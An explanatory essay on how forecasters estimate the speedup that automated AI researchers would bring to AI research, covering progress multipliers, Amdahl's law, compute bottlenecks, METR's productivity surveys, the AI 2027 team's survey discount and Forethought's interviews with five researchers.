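# Asking AI researchers how much automated colleagues would speed up their work

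## Why forecasters ask researchers to imagine automated colleagues

AI companies already use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. If those systems keep improving, they may eventually do most of the research. Forecasters try to estimate how fast AI would improve after that, in a period they call the takeoff. To model it, they need a figure for how much faster research would go in a laboratory with a very large staff of fast, skilled AI workers. No such laboratory exists, so they describe one to AI researchers and ask how the pace of work would change.

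### How a laboratory makes progress

AI research runs in a loop. Someone has an idea for improving a model, writes code to test it, runs the experiment on the company's chips, analyses the results, and uses them to choose the next idea. Eight researchers in industry, nonprofits and universities described roughly this process to Owen (2024) for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Six of them stressed planning and forming hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that this takes little time compared with the coding and debugging that follow. Owen could not estimate how their time was divided, because planning overlaps with reading other work and designing experiments.

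*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the widely read AI development scenario AI 2027, sketches a month of research at a large AI company. One big training run uses most of the computing power, or compute, and several teams share the rest. Each team does about one small training run a week and debugs its code at miniature scale in between. Ideas that work at one scale are tried at a larger one, and the best go into the big run. While one team writes code, the chips run another team's experiment, so a company that suddenly coded much faster would have no stock of idle chips for extra experiments.

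The loop depends on skill and computing power as well as the hours people spend on it. The most important skill for this subject is *research taste*, which means choosing the right experiments to run and drawing the right conclusions from them. Two teams with the same chips and equally fast programmers can learn at very different rates if one of them picks better experiments. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, names taste and judgement as an area where people still have the advantage. The advantage may be shrinking. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off on a detour, gave various Claude models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model or the human had the better next step. Its best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But the human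 had chosen badly in all of these cases, and on a separate set of 127 where the human had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time.

*Experiment compute* is the computing power a laboratory has for testing ideas. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs for released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. The share for final training runs is smaller than in Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch, although the categories don't match exactly and the estimate covers one company in one year.

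### Software progress and computing power

A company can get a better model by using more compute or by using its compute better. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give GPT-3 as an example of using more compute. It was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, and the added scale let it write working code and translate between languages. They count nearly everything other than hardware as software, including the structure of the model, the training algorithm, the methods for getting good data, and the "scaffolding" that lets a finished model use tools or work in several steps. *Software progress* is improvement from any of these, and many authors call it algorithmic progress.

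One way to measure AI progress is to track how much compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Other estimates in the paper range from 1.5 to 10 times a year, depending on the size of the models and how much of the training process is counted. Abilities that earlier models lacked entirely are harder to measure. Eth and Davidson ask how anyone should measure the progress from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT, which came largely from making the model better at conversation and giving it a good interface.

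Takeoff forecasters mostly focus on software because improvements to it can feed back into AI development quickly. A lab can use a better algorithm in its next model almost immediately, whereas a better chip design has to be manufactured first. This is also why they hold compute fixed in their hypotheticals. They want to know how far AI researchers could get with existing chips, which also have to run the experiments.

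### The progress multiplier

Kokotajlo and Lifland express the speedup as a *progress multiplier*. They imagine the leading AI project under two conditions, one in which it uses AI to speed up its software research as it normally would and one in which it is not allowed to. In both, it can't add much compute. The multiplier is the number of weeks the project would need without AI help to make as much software progress as it makes in one week with it.

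Asking the question this way helps because nobody has to agree on a unit of progress. A researcher who cannot say whether algorithms improve by a factor of 3 or 10 each year may still have a view on how many ordinary weeks a very good week would equal.

A takeoff forecast needs this number because it converts research time into calendar time. If a piece of research would take humans $H$ years, and the multiplier stays at $M$ throughout, it takes

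$$T = \frac{H}{M}$$

years on the calendar. AI 2027's first step is from a *superhuman coder* to a *superhuman AI researcher*. The former does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best engineer, 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers. The latter does the same for all of AI research. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder already is a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise their median is that humans, working alone on fixed hardware, would need four years to close the gap. With a constant multiplier of 5, their figure for a superhuman coder, four years becomes 0.8 of a year, or about ten months. At 2 it would be two years, and at 25, their figure for the superhuman AI researcher, just under two months. (In their simulation the multiplier climbs from 5 towards 25 as the gap closes, and the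 step takes about 0.3 years.)

So an error in the multiplier directly changes the forecast date. Someone who accepts the rest of the forecast but thinks the multiplier is 2.5 should double the length of this step.

### Why more labour does not mean equally more progress

Thirty times the workers at 30 times the speed is 900 times the labour. Hardly anyone thinks research would go 900 times faster, because labour is only part of the loop. Computer scientists have a formula for this kind of situation, *Amdahl's law*. If a fraction $p$ of the time a process takes goes on one part of it, and that part becomes $s$ times faster while the rest stays as it was, the whole process becomes faster by

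$$S = \frac{1}{(1 - p) + p/s}.$$

Suppose that coding takes up half of a 50-hour research cycle and becomes 100 times faster. The 25 hours of coding shrink to 15 minutes, but the other 25 hours, spent waiting for experiments and thinking about the results, stay the same. The cycle now takes 25.25 hours, which makes it about 2 times faster ($1/0.505 \approx 1.98$), and making the coding a million times faster would barely improve on that. If coding had taken 90% of the time, the same hundredfold gain would have made the cycle about 9 times faster. The overall speedup is very sensitive to how the hours divide, which Owen's interviewees could describe only loosely.

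In a small real case reported by Anthropic, engineers with Claude writing most of their code merged about 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and human review of that code became a new bottleneck. For a laboratory with automated researchers, the usual worry is a shortage of compute for experiments. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a follow-up to his report with Eth, Davidson calls this the best objection to runaway software progress, an idea he takes seriously.

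Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that bottlenecks reduce the overall speedup. They suppose that a superhuman coder would speed up coding about 100 times, but guess that research as a whole would speed up only 5 times. But they dispute that shares of research time like these cap the multiplier, since an AI that picked better experiments would get more out of each research cycle.

### Why nobody can read the number off existing data

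Forecasters can't easily estimate the effect of automated colleagues from past data, because laboratories have added researchers and chips together. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies grew by a factor of 2 to 3 a year between 2023 and 2025, and that the stock of chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. The record includes no case in which skilled labour increased several hundredfold while compute stayed fixed, so anyone using it has to extrapolate a very long way, and the result depends on the model they choose.

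In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between research compute and cognitive labour, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is high, a laboratory short of chips can compensate with more cognitive labour. If $\sigma$ is near zero, it needs the two in fixed proportions, like taxis and drivers, and extra labour without extra chips adds almost nothing. Their baseline model implied that the two are strong substitutes, but an alternative model that accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments gave $\sigma \approx 0$. These results lead to opposite conclusions about takeoff. Whitfill and Wu also warn that their measures of research compute and wages are limited, and Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both of them, now describe the findings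 as inconclusive.

Evidence from current AI use is more relevant to the question but still doesn't answer it. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent estimated producing about 4 times as much output with Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as with no AI. Anthropic expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. Even an exact figure would measure people's output on their own projects with the AI available that spring, not how fast the company's software improved. A factor of 4 in output is also far from 900 times the labour.

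Some small cases also look more like the imagined laboratory. In April 2026 Anthropic described a project in which a group of Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in around a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They designed every experiment, but humans picked the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Abundant AI labour probably helps most when results are easy to score and experiments are cheap, so the gain on this problem is a poor guide to the gain across a whole company.

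Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) doubt that more of this evidence will settle the matter as automation proceeds. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, they found that people who expect fast progress and people who expect slow progress can each reconcile the same observation with their view. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, those who expect fast progress see the start of an acceleration. Those who expect slow progress reply that these tasks are unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means reaching the next bottleneck sooner.

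A better method would be an experiment in which companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this, but note that it is expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of human labour. They say it would be cheaper still to survey managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. Asking people is also useful because researchers and managers have seen what happens when a team gains two good engineers or loses half its chips, and some of what they learned appears in no dataset. It is much less clear whether that knowledge applies to a 900-fold change. In a December 2025 disclaimer, Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement, and say that there is not enough evidence to do without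 it.

### What the researchers are asked to imagine

Forecasters have put the question in several ways. The most direct is to describe the whole scenario and ask how fast overall progress would be. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, researchers were asked to imagine 30 AI copies of every person at their company, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers centred on 2 to 20 times the current pace, with a lot of uncertainty.

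Other surveys change one input at a time. Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on informal polls about how much slower a researcher's work would go with a tenth of the compute, and asked some friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as its best person rather than its median one. These scenarios are closer to situations respondents may have seen, but the forecaster has to make further assumptions to combine the answers.

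Forecasters can also ask researchers to simulate the work. The researchers go through a stretch of their own projects as though the future AI were already available, and estimate how far they would have got. This takes longer than filling in a survey, but it makes them think about particular tasks, including those where even a thousand automated colleagues would have to wait for an experiment to finish.

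## Deciding which speedup to ask about

An engineer who says AI makes her three times faster might mean that the tasks she hands to it take a third of the time, that she produces three times as much useful work, or that her project will finish in a third of the time. All of these can differ from how much faster her company's software improves, which is what a takeoff forecast needs.

| Speedup | In plain words | Compared with the row above |
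|---|---|---|
| Time per task | How much longer would these tasks take without AI? | |
| Value of one person's work | How much more valuable is this person's output? | Lower if the tasks are ones she does because AI made them cheap, higher if they are her tasks from before AI |
| Length of one project | How much sooner does the project finish? | Usually lower, because projects also wait for experiments, reviews and colleagues |
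| A company's software progress | How much faster do its algorithms, data and methods improve? | Usually lower, because projects share chips, but higher if AI also picks better projects or does research by itself |
| Overall AI progress | How much faster do AI systems improve, counting added computing power? | Lower, as long as new chips arrive at the old rate |

### Faster tasks and more valuable work

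The time AI saves depends on which tasks one counts. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes the old tasks that filled people's days before AI from the new tasks they choose now that AI is available (METR, 2026). In one of its examples, an engineer writes documents, which take an hour each, and code changes, which take five. AI cuts the time for a code change to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. The value of her work is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes, so her best plan is to give half her time to each, with or without AI.

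In an eight-hour day, the engineer used to finish 4 documents and 0.8 of a code change. With AI, she finishes 4 of each. Her old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, a speedup of 1.67. Her new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, a speedup of 3. The value of her output has risen from $\sqrt{3.2}$ to $\sqrt{16}$, a factor of 2.24. All three figures are correct for the same engineer using the same AI.

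Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, prove that the three always come in this order under certain conditions:

$$\text{speed uplift on old tasks} \;\leq\; \text{value uplift} \;\leq\; \text{speed uplift on new tasks}.$$

If the engineer divides her time as well as possible, and doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, then AI makes her work between 1.67 and 3 times as valuable. With AI, she could have done 1.67 times as much of her old mix of tasks, so the new mix she chose must be worth at least that much. Without AI, she could have done the new mix at a third of the scale, so the old mix she chose must have been worth at least a third as much as the new one.

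People may not meet these conditions. They choose tasks by how much they think AI helps, and sometimes spend time on a tool because they expect to get better at it. METR warns that effects like these could reverse the order.

The speedup on new tasks can exceed the gain in value by any amount. Cunningham and Whitfill call the extreme case a "Cadillac task", one that people take up only because AI has made it quick. One of them began using an AI coding agent to build personal apps in minutes, each of which would once have taken him months. But he had built almost none before, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

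Measurements of work that people already do with AI have this problem. In an analysis of coding transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that AI-assisted tasks went about 1.5 to 13 times faster, and treated this as a soft upper bound on the true gain. Starting from a list of old tasks doesn't fully solve the problem. METR discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory that Claude raises productivity by about 17%. They found that people regularly used Claude for about 11% of tasks, weighted by wages, and worked five times faster where they used it ($0.11 \times \ln 5 \approx 0.18$). The tasks came from a standard catalogue of occupations, but the speedup came from the requests that people chose to send to Claude. METR thinks the estimate is probably too high, because someone who gets a paragraph translated five times faster may not do the rest of her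 translating any faster.

### What 349 technical workers said

METR tested the difference between speed and value by surveying 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR found them through GitHub, X, university and conference directories, and its own staff and their contacts. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, though the rate was much higher among staff and contacts. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. Respondents averaged 12 years of programming but only 7 months of using AI coding agents, and half regularly used Anthropic's Claude Code. This was a convenience sample, and people with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to finish a long survey about it.

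One question was about speed, meaning how much AI had changed the time that tasks take. Three were about value, which METR defined broadly as whatever the respondent, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The Financial Times, in *Are we thinking about AI and productivity all wrong?*, printed their wording. They asked for:

- the number of people with the same skills and knowledge, but no AI, whom the team would have to hire to replace the respondent;
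- the months the respondent would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's;
- the fraction of their current value that they could still produce if AI tools became unavailable.

The median speed uplift was 3, while the medians for the value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2. METR had expected speed to be higher, but was more surprised that the value questions gave different answers. Someone who would have needed two months to do last month's work without AI should also say they could have produced half the value without it, but the answers to these two questions differed noticeably. The Financial Times reports that the fraction question gave the lowest figure, but puts that figure at 1.6, not 1.4. METR had also expected higher answers to the hiring question than to the months question, because people working in parallel lose time to coordination, but it found no clear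 sign of this. So even when a forecaster has decided to ask about value, the wording can move the median gain from 40% to 100%.

METR also asked one of the value questions about other years. The median respondent put their value uplift at 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. The 2025 figure relies on memory and the 2027 figure is a forecast, so the series mostly shows how people think their own gains are changing.

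METR also checked the survey responses for careless or contradictory answers. It gave each response points for problems such as hours that added up to 150% of a working week, speed and value answers that pointed in opposite directions, or value uplift that fell over time. It removed 10 of the 359 respondents for scoring more than 5 points. About a third scored no points, and most of the main results don't depend on the cutoff, although the median speed answer changes somewhat with it. Answers to the different value questions were moderately correlated. METR also asked how much pay people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29% of salary. It considers this weak evidence, partly because an employer gets most of the benefit when an employee becomes more productive.

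Checks like these can show that a person's opinion is stable, but it may still be wrong. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by 40 percentage points on average. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any subgroup, perhaps because they knew about the trial and corrected their answers for it. METR weakly favours this explanation, but its staff may also have corrected too far, or do work where AI helps less.

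METR then looked closely at the seven people who gave an answer of at least 10 to two or more of the value questions, and found no convincing case of a tenfold gain in value. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that didn't fit METR's sense of what AI agents could do. One did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this showed a gain in output rather than in value. METR had too little information to judge the last two.

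A footnote to the survey shows how easily a large speedup can arise without much value. Suppose that an academic spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. AI does nothing for the other 90% of the week. If she compares the time this week's tasks took with the time they would have taken without AI, her speedup is

$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 30 = 3.9.$$

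But 36 of her 40 hours produced what they would have produced before. If the website is worth as much to her research as 6 hours of ordinary work, her output is worth 42 ordinary hours, a value uplift of 1.05. METR had expected many cases like this and was surprised that the gap between speed and value in the survey wasn't larger. It suspects that Anthropic's staff may have been thinking of their new tasks when they answered the company's productivity surveys, which would make their estimates too high. In one of those surveys, Anthropic's research staff reported the fourfold gain in output of March 2026.

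### From one person to a whole company

A person's output can rise a lot without the project finishing much sooner. The Financial Times argues that individual productivity means little inside an organisation, because people depend on each other's work. It cites data from Faros, a software development platform, on 22,000 developers. The developers wrote more code and started more projects, but the work then spent longer in review and testing, and incidents tripled compared with a baseline of low AI use.

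METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone worked on the same project, so nobody could shift towards easier or less valuable tasks. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a fine-tuning script, a program that trains an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8.

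This speedup counts only active human time, so Amdahl's law limits how much it shortens the project's calendar time. If four weeks of a ten-week project are hands-on work and the rest is waiting for training runs and reviews, making the hands-on work 1.8 times faster makes the whole project only 1.2 times faster.

Adding up projects doesn't give the company's software progress either. One team with a better coding assistant can launch its experiments sooner, but if every team does the same, they have to queue for the same chips. A survey about individual output also misses some gains. METR mentions changes in how a company organises its work, and research that AI systems do by themselves. In a laboratory with 30 AI workers for every human, the second could be most of the total gain.

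Moving from software progress to overall AI progress requires an assumption about computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that about half of current progress comes from growth in training compute. If the two halves simply add up and compute keeps growing at its usual rate, a software multiplier of $M$ speeds up overall progress by

$$S = \frac{M + 1}{2}.$$

A software multiplier of 9 makes overall progress 5 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland convert an estimate of overall progress into one for software by doubling it, which would turn 5 into 10. The two methods nearly agree at high speedups, but at low ones doubling gives far too high a figure. It would turn an overall speedup of 1.05 into a software multiplier of 2.1, when the formula gives 1.1.

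METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the speedup of a whole company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The assessment also compares Anthropic with its own past, when its staff already had some help from AI, so it doesn't measure the speedup compared with having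 no AI at all.

### Faster than with which AI?

A question about speedup needs a baseline. Kokotajlo and Lifland's question compares a company using AI with one that has no "post-2024 AIs", rather than with one that has no AI, which would be the obvious baseline. The AI 2027 team reasoned that people find it easier to picture a recent situation than to remember working without AI, and that a recent starting point is more convenient for a model of takeoff. One critic replied that most readers would assume a speedup on the AI 2027 website was relative to no AI. The team was also inconsistent about the cutoff year. A survey form it sent to researchers excluded AI from after 2022, while the website's figures, as the team recalled, excluded AI from after 2023.

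The choice of baseline made little difference in early 2025, because the AI of 2023 hadn't helped much with research. It matters far more when the baseline is a strong model. METR's 1.8 is the speedup from Fable 5 over Opus 4.6. To compare Fable 5 with no AI, you would have to multiply that by the speedup from Opus 4.6 over no AI, which the pilot didn't measure because it had no group working without AI.

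A modern AI company with no AI at all is also hard to imagine, since its research consists of experiments on AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland aim to remove AI only from the work that human researchers do, so they let the no-AI company use AI in what they call a "static role". The company can run experiments on models, have them generate training data, or train a small model to imitate a large one. It can't use AI to come up with experiments, choose between them, write their code, or improve the training process itself.

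Kokotajlo and Lifland also had to decide how many people and chips the no-AI company has. Suppose a company automates most of its research and then lays off 900 of its 1,000 researchers. It might go on just as fast with AI, but without AI it would now be much slower, so its multiplier would rise sharply even though its AI hadn't improved. Adding chips could have a similar effect, because AI workers could make better use of them than humans could. To avoid this, they give every company the staff and compute of OpenBrain, the fictional leading company in AI 2027, projected forward as if nobody had automated any research. They allow any new human researchers time to settle in, and let compute grow by only about 1% so that researchers can test better algorithms. They call these rules inelegant and the fixed staffing the least bad solution they have found.

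These rules make multipliers comparable between companies and over time, but few respondents would think of them unprompted. The short version of the question asks about "your company", so a researcher will naturally picture their company's current staff and chips. If the company has already slowed its hiring because of AI, the version without AI will look weaker than it should under the rules, and the answer will be too high.

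### How 1.15 became 1.05

The AI 2027 team ran into most of these problems when it tried to estimate how much AI was already speeding up research. It asked a few researchers from leading AI companies, mostly in November 2024, for the current productivity multiplier on algorithmic progress. The team first reported that four researchers had answered about 1.1 to 1.2 for their whole company. It later listed five answers collected up to March 2025: 1.05–1.1, 1.15, 1.2, 1.3 and 2. Yet the AI 2027 website showed only 1.05 for December 2024.

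The main reason the team gave for going lower was that respondents confuse faster labour with faster progress. Progress also depends on compute and data, so a company whose researchers work 15% faster will improve its software by less than 15% more. One way to express the discount is as an elasticity, the power to which the labour speedup must be raised to give the speedup in progress:

$$1.15^{\alpha} = 1.05, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\ln 1.05}{\ln 1.15} \approx 0.35.$$

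If the same elasticity held for larger gains, researchers who worked twice as fast would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.27.

But the question had already asked about progress, so the conversion is right only for respondents who misread it and gave their labour speedup instead. If a respondent had understood the question and already allowed for compute, the conversion would apply the same discount twice. Judging by answers to other questions, the team thought that at least two respondents had misread it. They also thought this mistake was more likely on a written form than in a conversation.

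The team had other reasons to set the website's figure below the survey's. The website used a later baseline year, which should lower the number a little. The team also gave weight to its own opinion because it had spent more time on the question than the respondents had, though it admitted that they had the advantage of doing frontier research. It couldn't say exactly how it had got from the survey to the website's figure. It thought it had probably made the estimates mostly independently and then checked them against the survey. It described them as quick, rough guesses.

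The critic who had questioned the baseline worried that cutting a 20% speedup to 5%, especially after seeing the answers, could hide a real signal. He asked whether the team had chosen its correction in advance, or could write a question that needed none. He also doubted that so much of a labour gain would fail to turn into software progress, and would have guessed a loss of at most half. He thought the answers were out of date by April 2025, when the website showed 1.13 and he believed the true figure was closer to 2. The team still defended a large discount, but agreed that a new survey might well have a median of about 1.33.

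The direction of the discount seems right, but its size is much harder to defend. Five answers are too few to show how many researchers misread the question, and the team had no separate estimate of their labour speedup to convert. The team said it would adjust less if respondents wrote out sound reasoning for how they got from one speedup to the other.

### What the question has to specify

A usable question names the quantity and the unit of time, since hands-on hours and calendar weeks can give very different answers. If it concerns one person's work, it has to say whether to count old tasks, new tasks or value. It gives a baseline year and lists what the company may still use AI for. It also fixes the staff and chips on both sides of the comparison, and says which AI the company with AI has, because laboratories often use models that they haven't released. For a present-day progress multiplier,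 the question might read:

> Think of the software progress your company made last month, leaving out any that came from having more chips. Suppose it had had the same chips, and the staff it would have hired if AI had never helped with research. Its researchers could run experiments on AI models and use them to generate training data, but could not use AI to plan, code or analyse their research. How many months would the same progress have taken? How much faster did AI make your researchers' own work, and how did you get from that figure to your number of months?

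Asking for both figures lets the forecaster see whether a respondent has mixed up labour and progress, and avoids having to guess at a discount afterwards. It also makes the question longer and harder. Many of METR's respondents complained of fatigue, and the first change METR would make to its survey is to shorten it. METR also suggests putting questions about value to managers or to staff who study productivity, who may judge better than individual researchers what the extra work is worth to the company.

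## Asking directly about a fully automated company

Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson interviewed five current or former employees of leading AI companies in March 2024, and Forethought published the interviews in March 2025. They asked the most direct question, about the pace of progress at a fully automated company. The interviewers found all five people through their own professional networks, and thought the answers would best represent researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress over the next decade.

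### The scenario and the script

The interviewers described a company whose employees each have 30 AI copies. A copy thinks 30 times as fast as the person it replaces but is no more intelligent. It can do anything that person could do with a computer and the internet, including writing code and papers and talking to other workers. The compute for experiments and training keeps growing as it had in the previous several years, and the company gets extra compute to run the copies. Interviewees who asked were told that they could move copies to other jobs.

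The assumption of extra compute may be less generous than it sounds. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, once AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's, one leading developer's current compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A company with 1,000 researchers would need the equivalent of 900,000. In practice, though, some of that compute would have to come from the supply for experiments, which the scenario leaves unchanged.

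The interviewers began by asking each researcher for a big project of their own that had taken at least a month, ideally one that had improved AI capabilities. They then asked how long it would have taken with the AI workforce and what would have stopped it from going even faster. Whenever the researcher named a bottleneck, the interviewers asked whether the AI workforce could find a way around it.

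They then asked whether the AI workers could have added value in other ways, such as by doing the project better. One researcher expected thoroughly tested, well-documented code and a log of every experiment, including the reason for running it and the lessons from it. This could help later projects a lot without speeding up the first one.

The third question was about the overall pace of progress at leading companies. The interviewers asked how long it would take, with the AI workforce, to make the improvements in AI that would otherwise happen over the next 3, 10 and 30 years.

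The interviewers also had a list of possible ways around a shortage of compute, and skipped any the researcher had already brought up. They asked what would happen if no experiment ever had a bug, if the AI workers designed experiments better or ran them at smaller scale, and if the company divided its chips and staff better between teams. They then asked which tasks could quickly produce massive gains without running into a bottleneck, and finished by asking for any other thoughts.

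### What the five researchers answered

Each speedup is the ordinary time divided by the time in the scenario, so three years of progress in two years is a speedup of 1.5, and 60 years in three is a speedup of 20. The table gives each researcher's published answers, along with speedups and averages for overall progress calculated from them. The calculations use the middle of any range, so "4 or 5 years" counts as 4.5 in the averages. Each average is a geometric mean, which suits ratios better than an ordinary average.

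| Researcher | Speedup of a past project | Overall AI progress | Speedup of overall progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 years in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5; 2 to 2.5; 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 5 years in 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly far more | 60 years in 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 3 years in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10; 2.5 to 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3; 5 to 10 | 4.5 |

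Multiplying the five averages and taking the fifth root gives

$$(2.15 \times 3.33 \times 20 \times 5.35 \times 4.47)^{1/5} \approx 5.1.$$

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* also gives a geometric mean of 5, as do Kokotajlo and Lifland, who use that figure as an input to their own multiplier. The choice of period barely affects the mean, which is 5.0 using only each person's answer for the shortest period and 5.2 using only their answer for the longest.

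The choice of people matters more. Without Researcher 3, the same arithmetic gives

$$(2.15 \times 3.33 \times 5.35 \times 4.47)^{1/4} \approx 3.6.$$

Leaving out Researcher 1 instead would raise it to 6.3. A forecaster who uses the figure of 5 is therefore relying heavily on one person's belief that a company could make 60 years of progress in three. That person also didn't use any of the periods in the script. They may have turned the question around and estimated how much progress would fit into three years, which seems harder to judge than how long a known amount would take.

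The report summarises the answers as a speedup by a factor of 2 to 20, although Researcher 1's answer for the next three years was only 1.5. Researcher 4 described having "very wide bars", and this uncertainty can get lost when others cite the range. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, an article about automated AI research, attributes the range to interviews with AI researchers but doesn't mention that only five were interviewed. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) gives the same range for software progress and calls such estimates very speculative.

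The answers about past projects help show where the researchers differed. By Amdahl's law, a project that goes only 1.5 times faster with almost unlimited labour must have spent about two thirds of its time on things that labour can't speed up. For a project that goes 10 times faster, that share is about a tenth. Researchers 1 and 4 may disagree about what AI workers could do, or they may have chosen different kinds of project. It is hard to tell which, because the interviewers had promised not to ask for details of anyone's work.

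Researcher 3's answers about projects vary even more. Their conservative estimate was that an eight-month project would take three or four weeks, but they saw some chance that it would take only two to seven days, a speedup of roughly 35 to 120 times.

### Whether the speedup would last

Researcher 4 expected the average speedup to fall from 10 over three years of progress to about 3 over ten years. Researchers 1 and 5 expected it to rise over the longer period. Because these figures are averages, they don't show how sharply the pace would change within each period.

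If Researcher 4 is right, the company makes the first three years of progress in 0.3 years. The next seven years of progress take 2.7 to 3.7 years, a speedup of only 1.9 to 2.6. Researcher 1's answers imply a speedup of 1.5 for the first three years of progress, about 2.3 to 3.5 for the next seven, and 3.3 to 4 for the last twenty. The two expect very different things over the next few months, but Researcher 1 is more optimistic about progress beyond the first three years' worth.

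The main reason to expect a slowdown is that a company would get new chips at the same rate whether or not its researchers were automated. If its stock of chips grew by a factor of 3.3 a year, roughly the recent rate, it would be about 11 times as large after two years and 150,000 times as large after ten. To make ten years of progress in two, an automated company would have to do without nearly all the chips that ordinary researchers would have had for experiments and bigger models. One interviewee thought the AI workforce would first use up the easy advances and then get diminishing returns from better algorithms, unless compute grew to match. This fits Researcher 4's numbers well, although the report doesn't link the reasons to individual researchers.

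There are also reasons to expect an acceleration. One interviewee thought there would probably be a paradigm shift in the next 3 to 10 years, comparable to the discovery of the transformer, the design behind current language models. Exploratory work is valuable in a field in that state, and abundant labour would speed it up considerably. Another interviewee suggested having a huge number of AI workers tackle scientific problems, then training the next models to imitate what they produced together. Better models would then produce better training data, and so on.

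The script specified that the copies start with the abilities of the existing staff, but not whether the company could replace them with better models as it invented them. A researcher who assumed regular upgrades would expect the speedup to grow, while one who pictured the same copies working for ten years would not. So part of the disagreement over later years might come from different readings of the scenario rather than different views about research.

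Researcher 5's answers also show how roughly people estimate such long periods. They said that three years of progress would take one year, and that ten years of progress would take one or two. If ten years of progress took one year, the last seven would take no time. If it took two, the last seven would take one year, which is a more sensible speedup of 7. The researcher was presumably rounding, but the average speedup over the decade is 10 with the one-year estimate and 5 with the two-year estimate.

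### The wait for experiments

Most of the researchers thought that the time experiments take to run would be the main limit on the speedup. One said that their field already had a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so extra labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. Researcher 2 saw many opportunities for better algorithms. They guessed that greater use of low-precision arithmetic, which lets chips do more calculations per second, could make training twice as fast. Changes to the model's architecture, its data and its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model during training) could each double the speed again, they guessed. But finding out which changes worked would still require compute.

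Some experiments take a long time even if the company gives them all the chips they can use. *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* puts the time to train a new leading model at about three months, and Chan and colleagues say such runs can take three months or more. At a speedup of 5, the company would make as much progress during one of these runs as it used to make in more than a year. It could start new runs before the old ones finished, but each would produce a model based on methods that were already out of date. At a speedup of 20, those methods would be behind by about five years of progress at the old pace.

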